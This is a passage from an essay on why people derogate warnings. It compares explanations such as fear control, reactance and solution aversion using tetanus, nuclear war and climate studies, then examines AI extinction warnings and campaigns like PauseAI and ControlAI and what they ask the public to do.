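In another experiment, which did not mention reliability, 416 people read a claim from someone like Michael and judged how convincing it was. They found it 0.64 points less convincing if he had earlier said something unexpected rather than something expected.

Nobody had any reason to fear a cough remedy or to defend a habit against one. So people can lose trust in a source merely because a claim surprises them, at least in the first and last of these experiments. But none of the claims was a warning, and a real warning also gives people motives to disbelieve it.

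Distrust can even make a message backfire. In two other experiments, Collins and colleagues asked people how convincing a claim was before and after they learned who had made it. When the source was unreliable, the ratings fell by 0.72 points in one experiment and 1.73 in the other. People seem to have treated the endorsement as evidence against the claim. Once critics distrust the person giving a warning, each new warning could therefore make them more confident that nothing is wrong.

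The problem with disbelief as an explanation is that the other motives can produce it. The coffee drinkers in Sherman and colleagues' experiment would presumably have said they found the article unconvincing, but self-affirmation made it more convincing to them without any change in the evidence. Disbelief is a better explanation when people with nothing at stake find the claim just as implausible.

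### Five sets of predictions

The table gives the predictions of each explanation, which apply equally to attacks on people who warn that AI could cause human extinction.

| Explanation | Who derogates the warning | Are they afraid first? | What happens to derogation when the warning includes a clear action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear control | People who feel threatened and see no way to avert the harm | Yes | It falls, if they believe in the action |
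| Defence of a habit or self-image | People whose behaviour the warning criticises | Not necessarily | It falls if the action lets them keep the habit, and can rise if they must give it up |
| Reactance | People who feel that someone is telling them what to do or think | Not necessarily, but they are angry | It can rise, especially if the action sounds like an order |
| Solution aversion | People who dislike the remedy they associate with the problem | Not necessarily | It rises if they dislike the action, and can fall if they like it |
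| Disbelief | People who find the claim implausible or the evidence weak | No | It barely changes, unless the action makes the claim more plausible |

The last column alone can't show that fear control causes derogation. If derogation rises when a warning recommends a workable action, fear control can't be the main reason for it. A fall has several possible explanations, including fear control, so a researcher also needs to know who stopped derogating the warning and whether they had been afraid.

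### Comparing the explanations directly

*An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model* reports one of the few experiments that compare two of these explanations, Witte's model and the terror management health model. The latter holds that awareness of death changes how people respond to a warning, and that their response then depends on ego involvement, or how much of their sense of self they have invested in the behaviour. Among people with the same level of fear, Witte's model correctly predicted how persuasive warnings of arrest or serious injury were, but ego involvement was the better predictor for warnings of death. This favours self-image over fear control as the explanation when the threat is death, although the experiment measured persuasion, and people can be unpersuaded without attacking the message.

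Feinberg and Willer (2011) came closer to testing what an added solution does by varying how dire a message about climate change was and whether it offered solutions. According to Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, dire messages reduced scepticism about climate change when they offered solutions and increased it when they didn't, but only among people who believed strongly in a just world, where everyone gets what they deserve.

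A frightening message backfired when it lacked a remedy, as fear control would predict, but Witte's model gives no obvious reason why only believers in a just world should react this way. Feinberg's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, was that scarier messages give people who see the world as stable and fair more motive to deny them. A disaster that strikes the innocent contradicts that view, and a solution makes the two easier to reconcile. On this account, people are defending a belief about the world, much as they might defend a self-image. The evidence is thin. The first of the two experiments had 97 students, and Willer and colleagues later described the original studies as underpowered, meaning too small to detect such effects reliably, and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people.

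Reactance and solution aversion have had a better test, on a topic far from health or climate. In *Exploring the counteractive effects of mandating diversity training*, Jin, Fitzsimons and Kay (2025) asked people to remember or imagine compulsory or optional diversity training. Compulsory training provoked more reactance, and people who felt more reactance were more likely to deny that social inequity is a problem. This link was stronger among conservatives. Compulsory training on other subjects did not have the same effect, so the solution had to be both compulsory and associated with the problem people were denying.

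Jin and colleagues also found the opposite effect. Although making the training compulsory provoked some people into denying the problem, others took this as a sign that the problem was important and became more willing to acknowledge it.

None of these experiments compares fear control with all four rival explanations, but the clinic could come close. It could print one alarming account of tetanus in four versions: with no recommended action, with the injection, with a polite suggestion to wear gloves, and with an order to stay out of the garden until vaccinated. It would ask readers beforehand what they thought of vaccines and how common they believed tetanus to be, then ask how frightened they were as soon as they had read about the disease. Half the readers would complete a self-affirmation exercise. If fear control is right, both the injection and the gloves should reduce derogation,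 mainly among the readers who were most frightened and who trusted the remedy. If only vaccine opponents respond differently to the injection and the gloves, they probably dislike the remedy. If self-affirmation reduces derogation as much as the injection does, readers may have been protecting their self-image.

Even that experiment would be hard to interpret for readers who have more than one reason to reject the message. Alice is frightened and wants to believe that the leaflet is wrong, and Emma can offer her the respectable argument that she, Emma, has never met anyone with tetanus in forty years. If the clinic then tells Alice about the injection, she no longer has a motive to reject the leaflet, but she may still find Emma's argument convincing.

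## What happens when no one person can avert the threat?

A tetanus injection protects Alice whatever the other gardeners do. Researchers have mostly tested fear appeals on dangers like this one. People can brush their teeth or use condoms without waiting for a government to act, and they get much of the benefit themselves. Radon is similar. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte quotes the risk communication specialist Peter Sandman, who wrote that radon "offends no industry and costs no jobs" and requires individual rather than government action. But nobody can prevent a nuclear war or stop climate change alone. Those threats call for a treaty or a law, which one person can only help to bring about.

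The woman who lives beside the reactor has both kinds of remedy. After an accident, she can evacuate in her neighbour's car. To prevent one, the government would have to order a better safety system, which it might do if enough residents demanded it. She will think this is possible only if she believes that the system would work, and also believes three other things:

- that she can do her own part, such as signing a petition (self-efficacy)
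- that the residents can succeed if they act together (collective efficacy)
- that the government will respond to them (government efficacy)

People can hold one of these beliefs without the others. In *Can you picture it?*, Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024) asked 382 American adults how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements about climate change. Agreement averaged 5.11 for statements about collective efficacy, such as "We can work together to address climate change", but only 3.22 for statements about government efficacy, such as "the US government provides citizens with solutions".

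A person can have high collective efficacy without thinking that her own contribution matters. Suppose the government will order the safety system if at least 500 of the 1,000 residents sign the petition. If the others decide independently, the woman's signature makes a difference only when exactly 499 of them sign. The table shows how likely the petition is to succeed with and without her signature.

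| Chance that each of the others signs | Success if she doesn't sign | Success if she signs |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% |
| 60% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

In the last row, she can be sure that the petition will succeed and equally sure that it doesn't need her. (In reality she might also persuade her neighbours, which would make her worth more than one signature.)

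This makes Witte's Risk Behavior Diagnosis scale ambiguous when the recommended response is to sign a petition. The woman gives a 5 to each of the three statements about her ability to sign. If she is thinking of the whole petition, she might also give a 5 to each of the three statements about whether signing works, for an efficacy score of 30. If she is thinking of her own signature, she might give each of those a 1, for a score of 18. Her threat score is 24 either way, so her critical value is either +6, which indicates danger control, or −6, which indicates fear control.

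*Evaluating the usefulness of Protection Motivation Theory* (Frantz, Bushkin and O'Keefe, 2024) reports seven online experiments with 3,761 American adults. Participants rated how easy and how effective it would be "for you personally" to address climate change through your actions, then did the same for "people in general". Their personal threat and efficacy ratings, together with their politics and background, explained 46.2% of the variation in their intentions to act. Adding the ratings for people in general raised this only to 46.8%.

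So collective efficacy may add little, but the question was not ideal, because "people in general" could mean millions of individuals who each fly less rather than a group that wins a new law. The list of intended actions also included reducing air travel and contacting an elected official, and collective efficacy might matter much more for contacting an official.

High efficacy ratings can also come from people who see no danger. Among the 1,184 people who denied that humans are warming the climate, 59 gave the highest possible answer to every efficacy question, presumably because they saw no problem that would be hard to solve. Witte's formula would classify them as being in danger control. On average, though, the deniers had less confidence in the remedies than other people did.

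### When protest reduces the danger

Witte's chapter suggests three ways people who live next to a reactor might control their fear. They might deny that an accident could happen, ignore the reactor, or "engage in reactance through angry protests". The third is a strange fit, because these residents are angry about a reactor, not a message.

Protest can also reduce the danger, and when it does, it is danger control by Witte's own definition. If the residents' anger leads the government to order a better safety system, they have done more to protect themselves than a neighbour who has calmly packed a bag, because a safety system can prevent an accident, while evacuation only limits the harm after one.

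Witte could reply that some protest only releases feeling. A man may shout at the gates every Saturday without expecting anything to change. A resident with a plan may be just as angry, so a researcher would have to ask what each expects the protest to achieve to tell them apart.

Officials who classify protesters as too frightened to think, and follow Witte's advice to talk only about the remedy, may send them evacuation maps when the protesters are asking for a safer reactor.

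### Nuclear war

Sandman recommended anger as a remedy for inaction seven years before Witte presented an early version of her chapter. In *Scared stiff* (1986), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he and JoAnn Valenti advised peace activists on how to talk about nuclear weapons. Many activists had joined after hearing the paediatrician Helen Caldicott describe what a small warhead would do to the town where she was speaking. Insiders called these speeches "bombing runs". Jane Wales, who ran Physicians for Social Responsibility, said in 1984 that the time for them had passed, because someone had interrupted one to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

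That listener complained about the missing remedy but did not call the danger exaggerated. Sandman and Valenti thought most Americans responded more quietly. They borrowed the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's idea of psychic numbing, in which people stop feeling a terror they can't live with and lose the energy to act. Graphic pictures of house fires may persuade someone to buy a smoke alarm. But if a man in a burning house denies there is a fire, they thought, more talk of danger will only deepen his numbness.

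Sandman and Valenti also explained why experiments on toothbrushing and seat belts might not apply. Those experiments try to raise concern in people who start with very little. For ethical reasons, hardly anyone had studied people who were already very frightened. Sandman and Valenti suspected that numbness comes mainly from the size of a possible harm, and that people act more readily on a smaller harm that is likely. This might be why campaigns against drunk driving seemed to work better when they warned drivers about losing their licence than about death. Witte's formula, by contrast, gives severity and susceptibility equal weight.

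The case for numbness is weak, however. Sandman and Valenti noted that the adults whose inaction they wanted to explain reported little fear, but this could mean either that people had buried their fear or that they were not very afraid. The article's evidence of hostility is weaker still. It quotes Frances Peavey, who in 1981 advised people who showed frightening films not to add more horrifying facts afterwards, because audiences could go numb, forget, or feel "so violated that they are hostile to the overall message". Peavey was giving practical advice, not reporting a measurement, and she described hostility to the message rather than to the speaker.

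Surveys better indicate how common these reactions were. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies. In a Pittsburgh survey, people on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three. Nationally, about 70% rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it, though 77% supported the proposed remedy, a mutual freeze on nuclear arms.

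A study by Tyler and McGraw, which Fiske discusses, compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who build shelters and store food. The two groups had opposite beliefs about efficacy:

| Group | Can nuclear war be prevented? | Can people survive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No |
| Survivalists | No | Yes |

The activists believed that citizens working together could influence the government, a belief that combines collective efficacy with government efficacy. The survivalists believed in an individual remedy and reported little worry. Most other Americans did not expect to survive, and Fiske found no evidence that they expected political action to make a difference.

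Activists were no calmer than other people, and some studies found that they were more worried and angrier. Fiske concluded that they differed mainly in how often they thought about nuclear war and in their political efficacy. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War?*, likewise traced inaction to a sense that individual action doesn't matter.

These findings support the link between efficacy and action, but they don't show that inactive people were controlling their fear. Fiske pointed out that most people do very little about any political issue beyond voting. Activism can also increase efficacy. Sandman and Valenti thought that signing a petition could start a cycle in which people learn more, become more hopeful and do more.

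It is also unclear which political belief matters. *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior* (1992) describes a survey of 140 adults about the arms race. Peace activists differed from inactive people in how much threat they perceived and how effective they thought particular tactics were, but not in perceived collective control. Someone may therefore believe that citizens could stop the arms race but remain inactive because she doubts that a particular tactic, such as writing to her senator, would help.

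The television film *The Day After*, broadcast in November 1983, was nearly a national test of a warning without a remedy. It depicted the aftermath of a nuclear war and did not address whether political action could prevent one. Some viewers felt more worried, and both viewers and non-viewers reported more hopelessness afterwards. But multiple studies found that the film had not changed people's views on nuclear policy.

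According to Fiske, no flood of mail or calls reached the networks, the newspapers, Congress or the White House. Some people did phone an antinuclear group's free number, mainly to ask for information. If frightened people usually turn on whoever frightens them, the network should have received many complaints. Their absence is weak evidence against that idea, since viewers who thought the film was propaganda might have told only their families. Even so, fear and hopelessness rose across the country without a visible attack on the people responsible for the film.

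Averages can also hide opposite reactions. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut thesis, describes an experiment with messages that aroused fear, increased efficacy or only gave information about nuclear arms. The frightening message made women more politically active and men less so. With equal numbers of men and women, the two effects could have cancelled out in the average. The drop in men's activity is not evidence that they derogated the message.

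### Climate change

Hart and Feldman reported in 2014 that American network television news seldom covered the effects of climate change and action against it in the same broadcast. If the extended parallel process model applies to collective threats, showing the effects without the action should make viewers more hostile to the message, especially those who doubt that society can act.

Troy and colleagues tested something close to this. After answering the questions about collective and government efficacy, people read one of four blog posts. One described a dark climate future in 2040, in which humanity had failed to come together. Another described a bright one, in which people had cooperated and burning fossil fuels could be illegal. A third put the dark future before the bright one, and the last was about handwashing. Readers then rated how afraid they were and how much they had argued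 with the post in their minds. The averages, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

| Blog post | Fear | Counterarguing |
|---|---|---|
| Handwashing | 1.63 | 2.86 |
| Bright future | 2.07 | 3.57 |
| Dark future | 3.88 | 3.09 |
| Dark, then bright | 3.21 | 3.54 |

The dark post was the most frightening, but readers did not argue with it significantly more than with advice on washing their hands. They argued more with the two posts that showed humanity succeeding, so describing a collective solution did not reduce their objections. Some may have found success implausible, and others may have disliked the idea of a ban on fossil fuels, which would be consistent with solution aversion.

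People's earlier beliefs about efficacy did make a difference. Readers with low collective efficacy argued more with all three climate posts than with the handwashing post, while readers with high collective efficacy did not. This fits the model's prediction that people who see no collective remedy will resist, but not its explanation that they resist because they are afraid. The dark post frightened readers with low collective efficacy less than it frightened those with high collective efficacy.

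The dark post caused the most fear among readers with low government efficacy, meaning little faith in the government, but those readers were no more inclined than others to argue with it. The other kind of low efficacy went with more arguing and less fear. Neither pattern fits fear control, in which fear and arguing should rise together.

Troy and colleagues suggest that people with low collective efficacy may know less about climate change, or may deny it. The study accounted for readers' political ideology but did not ask what they already believed about the climate. A person who thinks that warming is a hoax has a reason to argue with all three posts, and may also see little point in collective action. The study also had few readers who felt truly hopeless, since "low" collective efficacy was about 3.6, close to the middle of the scale.

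People's sense of efficacy can depend on their fear. Sandman and Valenti described a vicious circle in which people who feel powerless avoid thinking about nuclear war, and people who don't want to think about it find it convenient to feel powerless. In *Evidence for motivated control* (2015), Hornsey and colleagues argued for the opposite effect. They found that threat can increase people's belief in collective control over climate change, which they explained as a desire to believe that someone can do something. If this is right, a warning that offers no remedy may strengthen some readers' belief that there is one. It might also help explain why high collective efficacy and strong fear went together in Troy and colleagues' experiment, since people who were already worried had more reason to believe in collective action.

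### Do doom messages provoke resistance?

In *Climate Change Doom Communication From a Fear Appeal Perspective*, De Graaf, Bal and colleagues (2024) compared high-threat with low-threat messages in two experiments, with 154 and 368 people. The high-threat messages did not change people's intentions, motivation or acceptance of climate policies. They also made no difference to resistance, measured as scepticism, reactance, avoidance, rationalisation and denial of guilt.

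A large increase in resistance is unlikely, but the experiments could have missed a modest one. If each experiment divided people equally between two groups, the first had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, and the second a difference of about 0.29. The second figure matches the average effect of fear appeals in the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues.

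De Graaf and colleagues suggest that people had seen so many doom messages that one more had no effect. In a survey in De Graaf's dissertation, *Understanding (un)sustainable action* (2025), people who were tired of climate messages did less for sustainability. Reactance rather than inattention mediated this link, so they seem to have been annoyed by the messages instead of tuning them out. Everyone answered only once, so irritable people may have tired of the messages sooner. But if fatigue does cause reactance, people may attack a warning because they have heard it too often, whether or not it offers a remedy.

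The dissertation also separates four kinds of climate scepticism. People may doubt that the climate is changing, that humans are responsible, that the effects will be serious, or that efforts to stop climate change are worthwhile. The last kind is low response efficacy. Someone who accepts a climate scientist's warning but has no hope that any treaty will work would count as a sceptic on that part of the scale. If researchers add the four parts together, they can mistake a loss of hope for a rejection of the science.

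A much larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024), tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was meant to arouse negative emotions. The website Resilience describes it as a set of scientific claims about the effects of climate change, written in a doom-laden style. This message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. None of the eleven made people do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less.

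If most readers had found the doom message worthless or manipulative, they would probably have been less willing to share climate information. The tree-planting result isn't evidence of whether readers derogated the message, because they may have been discouraged, bored or busy. It does show that a message can make people talk more about a problem without making them work harder on it.

The main evidence that climate warnings backfire is still Feinberg and Willer's 2011 paper, *Apocalypse Soon?*, in which dire messages without solutions made believers in a just world more sceptical. The solutions were for society as a whole, so the study is closer than most to the case of a threat that requires a treaty. In the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change participants' belief in a just world. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, they gave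 45 online participants in 15 American cities an apparent puzzle that involved unscrambling sentences. Some participants got sentences suggesting that the world is just, and others got sentences suggesting that it isn't. After a dire warning, those who had read that the world is just were more sceptical and less willing to act than the others.

An experiment with a total of 45 people in two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 0.85 standard deviations. This helps explain why Willer and colleagues later proposed a much larger replication. In five replication studies with a total of 3,216 people, Voelkel and colleagues, including Feinberg, found limited evidence that three other highly cited climate messaging strategies persuade people.

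Results in favour of fear do not always replicate either. *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals* (2018) found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and intend more activism. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample but did not find those effects.

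How fear changes during a message may matter more than how strong it gets. In *Dynamic fear in fear appeals* (2024), a study of messages about climate pollution and health, people whose fear fell were more likely to protect themselves and less likely to deny the message. This result fits the old Yale idea that relief rewards people for accepting advice. It is harder to explain if the relief came from denial, because people whose fear fell most should then have denied the message more.

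### Judging the person who gives the warning

These climate experiments measured fear, belief, intentions, sharing or arguments against the message, but not judgments of its source. The closest measure is the counterarguing scale used by Troy and colleagues, but its items, such as "I did not accept the points made in the blog post", are about the argument rather than the author.

*Climate change or catastrophe?* (2024), from the University of Amsterdam, reports an experiment that measured the source's credibility. 241 people read a made-up interview with a climate scientist, who either used frightening language or didn't, and who gave either an abstract or a concrete recommendation about how to behave. The frightening language did not harm the scientist's credibility when she combined it with a concrete recommendation, and the combination also led to stronger intentions to act.

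This is the most direct support in the climate research for the idea that offering a remedy protects the messenger, but it comes from one experiment with about 60 people in each group, and fear may not explain the result. Readers might think a scientist who can say exactly what to do is more competent, just as they might expect a good clinic to mention the tetanus vaccine. Someone can also find a scientist slightly less credible without being hostile enough to accuse her of lying or of wanting a bigger grant.

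The experiment also had no version without a recommendation, so it only compared a vague remedy with a clear one. And a clear request is not always welcome, as Bilfinger and colleagues found with their appeals to individuals.

A concrete recommendation is easiest to give when the reader can carry it out alone. A scientist who thinks only a treaty will work can ask people to write to their representative, which is concrete and takes ten minutes. But readers who know how to write the letter may still doubt that enough other people will write one, that the government will listen, or that other countries will keep the treaty.

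## What do AI extinction warnings ask the public to do?

Some people who warn of extinction from AI don't even ask their readers to write to a representative. Others do, because they too think only a treaty or a law can avert the harm. So whether people have a clear action to take depends on which warning they have read and what they think a letter can achieve.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was one of the first warnings to attract wide attention. This open letter had 27,565 signatures by early May of that year. The signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. Two months after the letter, leading AI scientists and the heads of three large AI companies signed the one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*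 (2023). They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially every mental task. Huntington (2026), in a review of the same title, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, with close monitoring and a willingness to go to war against violators. A month later, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. Two campaign pages, ControlAI's *How You Can Help* and PauseAI's *Take action*, list what the public can do to help bring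 about a ban or a pause.

| Warning | Threat | Remedy | Who would carry it out | What a reader could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Loss of control of civilisation, and machines that might replace people | A pause of at least six months | AI companies, or governments if the companies did not | Nothing beyond adding a signature |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Extinction | None, except to make the risk a priority | The AI industry and governments, according to the press release | Nothing |
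| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | The death of everyone on Earth | A treaty that bans superintelligence | The major powers | Spread the word, write to a representative, pledge to march |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Harms from economic obsolescence to extinction | A ban with conditions for lifting it | Not stated, presumably governments | Add a signature |
| ControlAI, early 2026 | Extinction | A ban on superintelligence | Lawmakers | Contact lawmakers, do short weekly tasks |
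| PauseAI, early 2026 | Extinction | A global pause | Governments | Email politicians, protest, donate, recruit others |

### Threats without a task for the reader

The Center for AI Safety's sentence is the closest match to a tetanus leaflet that leaves out the injection. In 22 words, it names a threat and says that reducing it should be a priority. A reader might gather from the word "mitigating" that someone can do something, but not what. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, pointed out that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and he called on the AI industry and governments to make the same effort. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the sentence, but it committed them to nothing, and readers could not learn from it what the people building the technology planned to do about the threat.

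The Center for AI Safety has since added a page, *Take Action on AI*, where people can look up their representatives and send them a message about AI regulation. People who read the centre's warning in a newspaper may still see only the threat, unless they look up the centre and find this page.

The pause letter proposed a remedy, but one for other people to carry out. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the call as specific and aimed at "a very small pool". To show that a pause could work, the signatories said that society had already held back from other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning. In Witte's terms, this supports response efficacy but not self-efficacy. Similarly, the woman who lives beside the reactor might be reassured or infuriated to learn that engineers know how to make it safe.

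AI companies have since trained systems far more powerful than GPT-4. Witte thought that people rely on past experience when a message doesn't tell them whether a remedy works, so those who remember the letter may expect little from the next call for a halt.

The October 2025 statement gives the public a larger part in principle, because nobody could lift the ban it calls for without strong public support. But the public would have this power only after someone had imposed the ban, and the signatories don't name who should. Until then, readers can sign the statement. The Future of Life Institute has counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of Congress.

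### Small steps towards a treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares leave the ban itself to governments. Huntington, a doctor, thinks the danger is relevant to family physicians and their patients, but his review mentions nothing that either could do about it. Readers can find plenty of small tasks outside the book. In *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), MIRI asked people to buy copies as Christmas gifts, post reviews, make videos and start conversations. It hoped the world would take serious action if more people understood the situation. The book's website also has a template for a letter to Congress and a pledge to march in Washington.

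ControlAI's *How to Help* describes an automated form for contacting senators as the main thing an individual American can do, and the group's online tools take one to three minutes to use. In the template from ControlAI's *Write to your representative*, the sender urges the representative to call publicly for new laws and help form a coalition to ban superintelligence. PauseAI suggests more actions, including flyers, petitions and organising a protest. ControlAI says that every call, email and letter "makes a massive difference", and PauseAI describes emails to politicians as "completely overpowered".

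These campaigns strongly support self-efficacy, since almost anyone can fill in a form. But in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis, the information that made fear appeals more effective was a statement that the recommended response works, and the campaigners have less evidence to offer for that. ControlAI cites its own UK campaign as proof that contacting representatives works. PauseAI US's *Nationwide Action Workshop* cites research that even a handful of letters to a congressional office can have an impact. PauseAI US also reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. If all the calls and emails had gone to Congress, each of its 535 members would have received about nine, roughly the handful described in the research.

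Influencing a politician's office is only an early step towards a treaty. A letter may persuade a staffer, who may persuade a senator, who still needs a majority, the president's support and the agreement of other countries. Volunteers for PauseAI in Australia describe this early step in comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. One of them, a maths teacher with no political connections, began contacting politicians in early 2025 and found that it "actually works", but "way too gradually". Another spent about six hours on a first email and got a meeting, where a staffer said that AI policy was not the politician's department and that no constituent had ever raised it. The volunteer left "confused and demoralised", but carried on and now helps others to write.

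The campaigners do have one example of a company changing its behaviour after pressure. According to *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), more than 60 British politicians signed an open letter in August 2025 that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have intended to do so anyway, and early access is a far smaller concession than a pause.

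Political pressure could also backfire. Under the same post as the Australian volunteers, a commenter passed on the worry that better-organised political actors would take over a mass movement against AI. For example, AI companies might obtain an exemption from a global ban for their own research and use the ban to suppress competitors. Someone replied that even such a ban would mean less of a race than no regulation. The commenter answered that it could entrench the companies or leave China in the lead. Readers who find this worry convincing have a reason not to write, even if they are able to.

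### What people believe they can do

The polls that campaigners cite give little evidence of whether people see a letter as a remedy. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. Greg Colbourn gave more recent figures in a comment on *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post by plex (2025) about the October 2025 statement. Only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development, and 64% thought that superhuman AI should at least wait until developers prove it safe. One of the Australian volunteers recalled surveys in which four fifths of people were concerned about AI's negative effects and a fifth saw a risk of extinction within twenty years.

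These figures measure perceived threat and preferred policy. They do not show whether people think a ban would work, their government would agree to one, or their own letter would count. A person can favour a ban without expecting one. The nuclear freeze also had wide support, but most people did nothing to bring it about. The Australian volunteer had found it implausible that nobody else had contacted the politician when so many people were worried, and only later concluded that people can be worried without contacting anyone.

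To measure efficacy against extinction risk, a pollster would need to ask about each belief separately:

- Would an international ban prevent companies from building superintelligence?
- Would your government support a ban if most voters wanted one?
- Will enough people demand one?
- Could you write to your representative about it?
- Would your own letter make a difference?

Someone who answers yes to every question except the last has high collective efficacy but little reason to write. A poll would miss this if its only question were whether "we" can control AI.

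Some people write to their representatives without expecting much to come of it. In *my letter to my representatives on super ai*, April (2025) asked them to announce support for an international ban, a request taken from the template on the book's website. April expected a staffer to read the letter and thought its arguments "might or might not matter at all", but included them anyway, wanting politicians to weigh their constituents' arguments instead of just counting who is on which side. April also described the danger as abstract enough "for my emotions to be sort of in denial". Witte expects denial to get in the way of action, but April reports both denial and action. April may have used the word loosely, to mean that the danger is hard to feel strongly about.

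### How much can a campaigner honestly promise?

A clinic can truthfully tell people that a tetanus injection works, but a campaigner who thinks that one letter achieves almost nothing cannot add a similar assurance to a warning without misleading people.

The difficulty remains even if the letter is well worth writing. Suppose that without a treaty there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and that a treaty would remove this risk. A campaign of 10,000 volunteers raises the chance of a treaty by one percentage point. (All these figures are invented.) The average volunteer then reduces the risk of extinction by

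0.10 × 0.01 / 10,000 = 0.0000001

or one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 800 lives on average, an extraordinary return on a few minutes' work. But the volunteer's own chance of dying has also fallen by only one in ten million, which would hardly calm anyone who was frightened. "A massive difference" is a fair description of the 800 lives and a false one of the volunteer's own safety. If people control their fear when they see no way to protect themselves, the second figure matters more.

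Campaigners also have a practical reason to be honest about how much the actions they suggest would help. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, argues against presenting the danger as one of job losses or bioterrorism to make it easier to accept, because he thinks people are good at spotting such games and stop trusting whoever plays them. He relies on his own conversations with officials, not on experiments, but if he is right about playing down the threat, a campaigner who exaggerates the remedy should run the same risk. Soares admits that the officials in Washington who share his concerns can't solve the problem unless far more officials, there and abroad, get involved. On the same website, *Is the situation hopeless?* answers no, because the fight "looks genuinely doable". A person can believe that humanity is able to succeed and still doubt that a letter will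 help.

PauseAI is less guarded, telling readers that their actions matter more than they think and advising volunteers to leave out caveats about the danger unless someone questions them. The same page closes with "We can do this!", although a little earlier PauseAI concedes that there may not be much time and says only that "we can try".

Complete candour about an action's chances of success may put people off taking it. *Run for US or UK election with AI pause as an agenda* lists organising a protest among the "moonshots", which have a low probability of success. Its author isn't organising one, on the grounds that the movement needs more people first, but the movement would never get them if everyone reasoned this way.

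The campaigners' main answer is that political pressure works when enough people apply it. *Help me launch Obsolete*, a post about a forthcoming book, cites the Nuclear Freeze movement as a reason for hope and credits it with changing President Reagan's mind about arms control. Miller admits that PauseAI UK can't say exactly how a pause would come about, but describes two ways the group could help. In one, 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby every member of Parliament as persistently as the sugar industry lobbies Congress. In the other, a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister has to open negotiations.

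The largest march so far, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people by Miller's count and about 500 according to PauseAI. Half of them came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. Miller estimates that attendance doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, 300 marchers would become a million after about 82 months, near the end of 2032. A reader commenting on another copy of *One Year of PauseAI UK* calculated that the 10,000 volunteers would take about six years. That is slow for people who think time is short, such as Soares, who cites the heads of AI companies as expecting AI that outperforms human researchers within one to four years. But Miller doesn't rely on steady growth alone. In the scenario with a million marchers, an AI catastrophe first alerts the public, which volunteers can't promise and shouldn't want to.

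On the *March to Stop Superintelligence* page of their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares ask people to pledge to march in Washington only if 100,000 others pledge to do the same, because small marches "can send the wrong message". They promise nothing about one person's effect, and nobody who signs up has to worry about being one of a few hundred marchers. But the page also displays the number of pledges, which was 1,056 in May 2026, about 1% of the target. Visitors who doubt that enough people will join can see that too few have so far.

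## How do audiences react to AI extinction warnings in tests?

Johanna Roniger, then a master's student at Oxford, ran one of the first experiments on AI extinction warnings, and the one closest to the comparison of the two tetanus leaflets. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that AI is advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses it or because it escapes human control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

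Readers rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised their ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among readers of the fear article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI a 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it a 1 was a third of the control group's. If many readers had coped with their fear by denying the danger, we would expect more of them to rate it a 1. Readers of the fear and hope articles were also slightly more willing than the control group to look for information about AI risks and to start a conversation about them, whereas avoidance would have made them less willing.

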